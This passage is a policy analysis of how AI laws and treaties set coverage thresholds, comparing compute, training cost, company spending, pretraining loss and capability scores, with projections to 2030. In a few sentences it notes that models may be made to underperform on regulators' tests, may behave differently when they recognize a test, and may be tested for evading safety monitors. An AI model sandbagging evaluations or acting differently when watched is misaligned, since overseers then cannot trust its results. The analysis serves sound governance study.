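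Heim and Koessler trace much of the difficulty to the choice of performance measure. Prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows and is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to dangerous skills. Tests of those skills are more relevant, but scores can jump suddenly, and a developer could deliberately make a model do badly. Results also depend on the wording of the questions and on whether the model has been fine-tuned. They advise regulators not to use effective compute for now, though they think a company could use it internally to decide when to pause training and test a model.

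An industry-wide index would still miss the most efficient developers, because it corrects everyone by the same factor. A regulator could work out a separate factor for each developer, but that would require testing the finished model and comparing it with others. The threshold would then be a capability test expressed in operations, and the developer would no longer know before training whether the law applied.

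Even an index that tracked algorithmic progress perfectly could lower the threshold too fast. Heim and Koessler point out that algorithmic progress sets only the maximum rate at which the threshold has to fall to keep risk constant. A model of a given capability becomes less dangerous over time if, for example, defenders use AI to fix software flaws faster than attackers find them.

### A falling cap on training

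Proposals for a treaty to stop dangerous AI development would cap the compute anyone may use to train a model. Pistillo and colleagues cite two whose caps would start at 10^24 operations, well below the compute used to train current frontier models. To keep its margin of safety, such a cap has to fall as algorithms improve.

Barnett writes that governments would also have to gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and let rival states check compliance. The difficulty is that the cap eventually falls to a level that unmonitored clusters can reach. Suppose the treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s from monitoring. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. A cap that starts at 10^24 operations and is lowered as fast as algorithms improve would fall to that level in under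 18 months if they improve 3-fold a year, or in about eight months if they improve 10-fold a year.

Governments would then have to monitor smaller clusters or slow the progress. Barnett thinks some limits on AI research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Governments could enforce these limits by keeping track of the relatively few researchers who can advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly. This would be much less effective once AI systems can do the research. It would also fail if researchers moved to countries that refuse to cooperate, or if a government ran a secret programme.

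Developers could also link many small clusters over the internet and train one large model across them. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or having internet providers look for the traffic this training produces, though a skilled developer might be able to hide it.

A cap leaves less room for error than a reporting threshold. If a reporting law misses a model, the regulator can still ask about it later, but a dangerous model trained with less compute than the cap is much harder to deal with. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

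### Compute as a trigger for tests

A two-stage law uses the compute threshold as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the regulator, test the model and take basic precautions, and the test results determine any heavier duties. Heim and Koessler would also let developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

The AI Act already works partly this way, because a provider that successfully contests its model's classification avoids the heavier duties. SB 53 allows no such challenge, so a developer has the same duties for a harmless model above 10^26 operations as for a dangerous one.

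The exit makes over-inclusion less harmful, so legislators can set the initial threshold low. They have good reason to, because fine-tuning, tools and better prompts can improve a finished model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, according to Heim and Koessler, or up to 30 times according to Pistillo and colleagues. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would. This would also cover many of the efficient developers that a higher threshold misses.

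However, a low first threshold means more tests. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, a threshold of 10^25 would cover about three times as many new models in 2028 as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Models below the first threshold never get tested, so this design only delays under-inclusion. Transformer mentions a clause in earlier versions of SB 1047 that also covered models with capabilities similar to those above the threshold, and admits it is "a bit of a fudge". A developer can't know whether the clause applies without running the tests that the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary for smaller models.

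### The six designs from 2026 to 2030

To compare the designs, suppose the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses 10^27 operations and that this figure grows fourfold a year. It would reach 2.6 × 10^29 in 2030, close to the 2 × 10^29 that Epoch AI considers feasible. Suppose also that an efficient rival matches the largest model each year with a twentieth of the compute, and that algorithms improve threefold a year. If a model takes an average developer 10^26 operations to copy in 2026, the compute needed to copy it then falls by two-thirds each year.

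Most of the designs start at 10^26, but the cap starts at 10^24 and the two-stage law keeps its first threshold at 10^25. The regulator with power to amend the threshold does so once, at the end of 2028, and sets it at a tenth of the largest run. The schedule rises fivefold a year, the growth rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020. All figures are for the end of the year.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
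|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training runs* | | | | | |
| Largest run | 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 6.4 × 10^28 | 2.6 × 10^29 |
| Efficient rival | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| Copy of a 10^26 model from 2026 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| *Thresholds* | | | | | |
| Regulator amends once | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
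| Schedule | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 6.3 × 10^28 |
| Tenth of the largest run | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^28 |
| Adjusted for algorithms | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Falling cap | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Two-stage, first number | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

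Whether a threshold covers too few models or too many depends on its purpose. In the second column of the next table, "under" means that the threshold misses the efficient rival, and "over" means that it also covers many models well behind the frontier. In the third column, "under" means that it misses the copies.

| Design | If the aim is the leading models | If the aim is a fixed capability | Depends on a hardware forecast? |
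|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator amends once | Under in 2026 and 2028, over in other years | Under from 2027 | Only if the regulator sets numbers in advance |
| Schedule | Under every year | Under from 2027 | Yes |
| Tenth of the largest run | Under every year | Under from 2027 | No |
| Adjusted for algorithms | Under in 2026, over from 2027 | About right | No |
| Falling cap | Over every year | Over every year, on purpose | Partly |
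| Two-stage | Over, but tests release weaker models | Over until early 2029, then under | No |

The two-stage law does best until early 2029, because it covers the efficient rival throughout and testing can exempt models that don't need attention. After that, copies of today's 10^26 model take fewer than 10^25 operations to train and would not be tested. The regulator could lower the 10^25 threshold, but then many more developers could afford to reach it, as happens with the threshold adjusted for algorithms. That adjusted threshold falls to 1.2 × 10^24 operations by 2030. Starting from 2025 rental prices, that much compute would cost roughly $230,000 to $350,000 if hardware price-performance keeps improving 49% a year, which thousands of companies and some university groups could afford.

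The scheduled threshold is the design most exposed to a hardware limit. Of the fourfold yearly growth in the scenario, better price-performance accounts for about 1.5-fold and higher spending for 2.7-fold. If chips stopped improving at the end of 2026 and spending kept growing at the same rate, the largest run of 2030 would be about 5 × 10^28 operations. The scheduled threshold would be 6.3 × 10^28 by then, so the law would cover no new models. If spending stopped growing too, the law would stop covering new models by mid-2028. In that case, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would stop rising.

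Better hardware affects the falling cap mainly by making it harder to enforce. If the treaty measures clusters by their computing speed, faster chips make a cluster of the permitted size smaller, cheaper and easier to hide, but they don't change how soon the cap reaches unmonitored clusters.

A hardware limit would not directly change the numbers in the other designs, though fewer developers could afford to cross them. The two-stage law depends much more on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, copies would start to go untested at the end of 2027. If they improved 1.57-fold a year, the first number would last until early 2032.

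## Would a measure other than compute hold up better?

Some measures would hold up better, but each lacks something that compute offers. Capability tests remain meaningful when training becomes more efficient, but they can't be run until a model exists. Rules based on a company's spending cover leading companies that train efficiently, such as Anthropic, but miss small firms that copy them. Limits on training cost become outdated faster than limits on compute. Limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, seem to become outdated about as fast.

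Developers know how much compute a model will use before they train it, and regulators can check the figure, but developers keep needing less compute to reach the same capability. A replacement measure has to be less affected by these efficiency gains without being much harder to know before training or to check.

### Training cost

California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047), vetoed in 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have estimated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. They would therefore have known in advance whether the law applied, and a company that owned its chips could not have claimed a lower cost than one that rented them.

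Whether a run was covered would still have depended on chip rental prices. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours, so it costs more than $100 million only if an H100 rents for more than about $1.45 an hour. A developer who started when rents were low could have been exempt, while a rival who did the same run six months later at higher rents was covered.

From January 2026, the $100 million would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. That index tracks things like housing and food, which get more expensive, while computing gets cheaper. Let i be the inflation rate and h the yearly gain in price-performance after inflation. After t years the limit is (1 + i)^t times as many dollars, and each dollar buys h^t ÷ (1 + i)^t times as many operations. Inflation cancels out:

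operations at the limit = starting operations × h^t.

If price-performance improves by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer could buy 7.3 times as many operations after five years without reaching the limit. The table assumes 3% inflation.

| Rule | Limit after five years | Operations it buys, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $100 million | $100 million | 6.3 times |
| Indexed to consumer prices | $116 million | 7.3 times |
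| Adjusted to keep operations constant | $16 million | The same |

Indexing the dollar limit to inflation therefore slightly worsens the drift in how many operations it buys. To keep that number constant, legislators would have had to cut the limit by 31% a year. Indexing did suit the aim of sparing small companies, because $100 million in constant dollars stays about as hard to raise from one year to the next.

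The bill covered only models that met both conditions, so the stricter one would have determined coverage. At 2025 rental prices, a run of 10^26 operations cost $140 million to $210 million, which made compute the stricter condition. At the same 49% a year, that run would have cost less than $100 million within one to two years. After that, developers could have exceeded 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and stayed exempt. The bill would have let a state agency change the number of operations from 2027, but not the $100 million. If the agency had lowered the number to cover efficient developers, those spending less than $100 million would still have been exempt.

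Better algorithms also make a cost limit less effective over time. If they improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year. The cost falls by a factor of about 4.5 (3 × 1.49), because the price of compute also falls by a factor of 1.49 a year.

### The company instead of the model

SB 53's $500 million revenue test counts affiliates' revenue and uses the previous calendar year. Accountants already check revenue, and few companies want to report less of it. But a company can build a strong model before it sells much. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was well below $500 million, though its models were already among the strongest.

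Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds quoted earlier, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested regulating the companies that develop frontier models, and identifying them by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). One of their reasons is that many risks depend on how a company behaves across all its models, including how well it guards them and what it uses them for internally. The Hugging Face break-in fits this argument because it involved several models, one of them unreleased.

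A spending test would solve the problem that Anthropic's disclosure revealed. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, so it would be far above any plausible limit, however few operations each model took. Research spending also covers much more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work besides the final training of released models.

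Companies could try to get below a spending limit by relabelling research as product development or moving it to another firm. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) address the similar problem of how to limit the computing that companies use to improve their models. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to avoid it, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that matters. They note that the simplest robust rule is to count everything an AI company does. A law could likewise count a company's total spending, which is much harder to relabel than research spending.

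A test based on a company's revenue or spending would not cover a small firm that builds a capable model. Suppose training a model costs $100 million at the end of 2026. If the cost falls 4.5-fold a year, an equally capable model will cost about $5 million two years later, and a startup with a budget of $20 million could train it. If the law used only a revenue or spending test, that startup would have no duties. Under SB 53 it would have some, but only if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Big spenders usually reach a given capability first, which gives the regulator some warning but puts no duties on the firms that follow.

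### Pretraining loss

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it 50% would have 0.69. Perplexity is e^loss, or 2.5 and 2 in these examples. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

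In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. He suggests "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity (the loss) of about 0.68 to 0.70. The agreement would be voluntary, but a law could use the same number.

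A loss threshold would cover efficiently pretrained models that a compute threshold can miss, because loss falls whether a developer uses more operations, a better algorithm or cleaner text. Developers can also forecast loss fairly well from smaller runs, and they can monitor it during training and stop before they cross the threshold.

It is harder to say how long a given limit would last. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the figures OpenAI published for 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.69 would take nearly ten years at the old rate and 16 months at the new one.

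Loss per token can't be compared directly between companies. As Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 300. If one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 350, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.86. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes the difference. Loss also depends on the test text. OpenAI used a small sample of its own private code, and newer models train more on code, which may explain some of the recent fall in loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the text secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

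The more serious problem is that loss does not reflect anything done after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures he used, which combine OpenAI's losses with an Anthropic index of test results.

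| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 might therefore have missed most of the progress that followed.

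*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) criticizes AI laws for assuming that progress comes from larger pretraining runs. This criticism applies even more to loss as a measure than to compute, because California's compute total at least includes the operations used in reinforcement learning.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how quickly this weakens a limit on loss. Vladimir Ivanov fitted a line to 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict their capability from loss and release date. At a fixed loss, capability rose 6.9 points a year on an index from Epoch AI, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models. So 52% of the progress would have continued under a limit (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' models.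 The share could also rise under a real limit, because developers would put more effort into the later stages.

A cap on compute would do about equally well. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of compute times algorithmic efficiency, compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. The share of progress that would continue under a compute cap is then

ln 3 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 5) = 41%.

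With 10-fold algorithmic progress it would be 59%. Ivanov's estimate for loss is between the two.

Developers can also manipulate loss. Larsen and colleagues, and Ivanov, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. Anyone would notice that trick, but a company could choose training data that raise the test-set loss less obviously. It might also train the model for something other than predicting the next token, which would make it unclear what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues therefore want competent auditors who can read the training code and data. They add that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using, so progress could jump if the limit were relaxed or broken. They still think a loss limit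 would be better than none.

### Capability scores

A law could also apply to any model that reaches a certain score on tests. This measure comes closest to what legislators care about, and more efficient training can't weaken it, because a model that reaches that score is covered whether training took 10^24 operations or 10^27.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many tests into one number. It uses a formula in which a model of capability C, taking a test of difficulty D, gets a score of

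1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where s describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. If s(C − D) rises from 0 to 1, the score rises from 50% to 73%, but if it rises from 4 to 5, the score rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%. At that point a few badly worded questions matter more than a real improvement. Such a test is saturated, and a law that names it can no longer tell strong models from stronger ones. AIME, the mathematics competition on which DeepSeek measured R1, went this way quickly. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 edition, about seven months after R1's release.

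An index can survive saturation as long as its operators keep adding harder tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that tests leading models, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The choice of tests affects how fast AI capabilities appear to grow. The best score on the Epoch index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports no acceleration on an index built from a different test, WeirdML V2. One possible reason is that this test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained for. A regulator who relied on that test would have set a different threshold and covered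 different models.

The scores are also imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Ivanov cites a pace of 16.6 points a year for the best models, so the interval is as wide as five months of progress. A threshold meant to follow the leading models would have to rise by about 16.6 points every year.

Timing is a bigger obstacle, because duties such as protecting a model from theft have to start during training, before anyone has final test results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to predict test results from facts such as compute or release date. It forecast that by early 2026 the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best published scores were around 81%. That is a good forecast for the industry, but a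 developer near a legal threshold would need one for its own model. Testing unfinished versions during training would help, because the developer would learn of a problem months before release.

A law based on test scores also needs someone to run the tests. Companies now want high scores because customers compare them, but a law that imposes duties above a certain score gives them a reason to want low ones. A company could hold back a model's performance in the regulator's tests while advertising better results elsewhere. That contradiction would be easy to spot in a public model, but much harder in one that only the company uses. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's own index gives 186.3 to an internal model and 179.4 to the best public one. Outsiders can't test the internal model unless the company lets them. Models may also behave differently when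 they recognize a test, and Pachocki expects them to get better at that.

### Combining several measures

Whether a law requires all of its conditions or any one of them matters more than how many it has. If it requires all of them, as SB 1047 did, a developer can avoid the law by making sure a model fails just one. The 2022 rule on AI chips had the same loophole. If meeting any one condition is enough, the law is harder to avoid but covers more models that don't need attention.

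The EU combines measures by judgment. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the European Commission should consider when it decides whether a model below 10^25 operations belongs among the most capable:

- the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used for training, or related facts such as its cost, duration or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
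- test results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, and its number of registered end users.

This would let the Commission cover a model like R1 without changing the threshold for everyone else. But the developer has little certainty, and several of the facts become known only after release. The Commission also has to notice the model, though an independent panel of scientists can alert it.

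Anthropic's 2026 draft bill covers only developers that meet both a threshold of 10^25 operations and a test of company size, so a small developer with a capable model stays exempt. Faisal reports that Kaplan proposes combining a capability score with tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

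California's November recommendations rely less on thresholds. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, which make a threshold unnecessary for the basic duties. The Governor of California also announced proposals for independent testing at every stage from training to deployment and for a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The cap would regulate an activity instead of a type of model. Two recently signed laws provide for the testers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. But no state could have every model tested at every stage, so officials would still need a rule for choosing which ones to test first.

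The same question applies to SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide to the law, Singer and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early design decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies disclose how they handle risks, and public bodies verify what they say. For that purpose, it is better to cover too many developers than too few, because an unnecessary report is a small burden while a missing one leaves a gap in the evidence. They also advise California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, which it would need before any law could depend on test results.

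### What wears each measure down

The table runs from the measure that wears out fastest to the one that lasts longest.

| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Easiest way around it | What wears it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Yes | Yes, from chip-hours and market prices | Start when rents are low | Better chips and better algorithms, about 4.5-fold a year |
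| Training compute | Yes | Yes, from chip records | Distil another model | Better algorithms and data, about 3-fold a year |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly | Only with shared test text and access to the model | Do more reinforcement learning | Later stages of training, which supply about half of progress |
| Company spending | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Relabel research or split the company | Cheap copies by small firms |
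| Capability score | No | Only with access to the model | Underperform on purpose | Saturated tests, which someone has to replace |

Compute and loss are too close to rank with confidence. Where company spending ranks depends on the law's aim. A spending threshold should keep covering the leading developers for many years, because their budgets keep growing. But once small firms can copy a given capability, a spending threshold covers it no better than a cost limit does. If the aim is to cover a fixed capability, only test results remain meaningful.

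Training cost is the only measure in the table that better chips directly weaken, because they let developers buy the same compute for less money. If hardware reached a limit, a cost threshold would therefore gain the most useful life, but it would still last only as long as a compute threshold.
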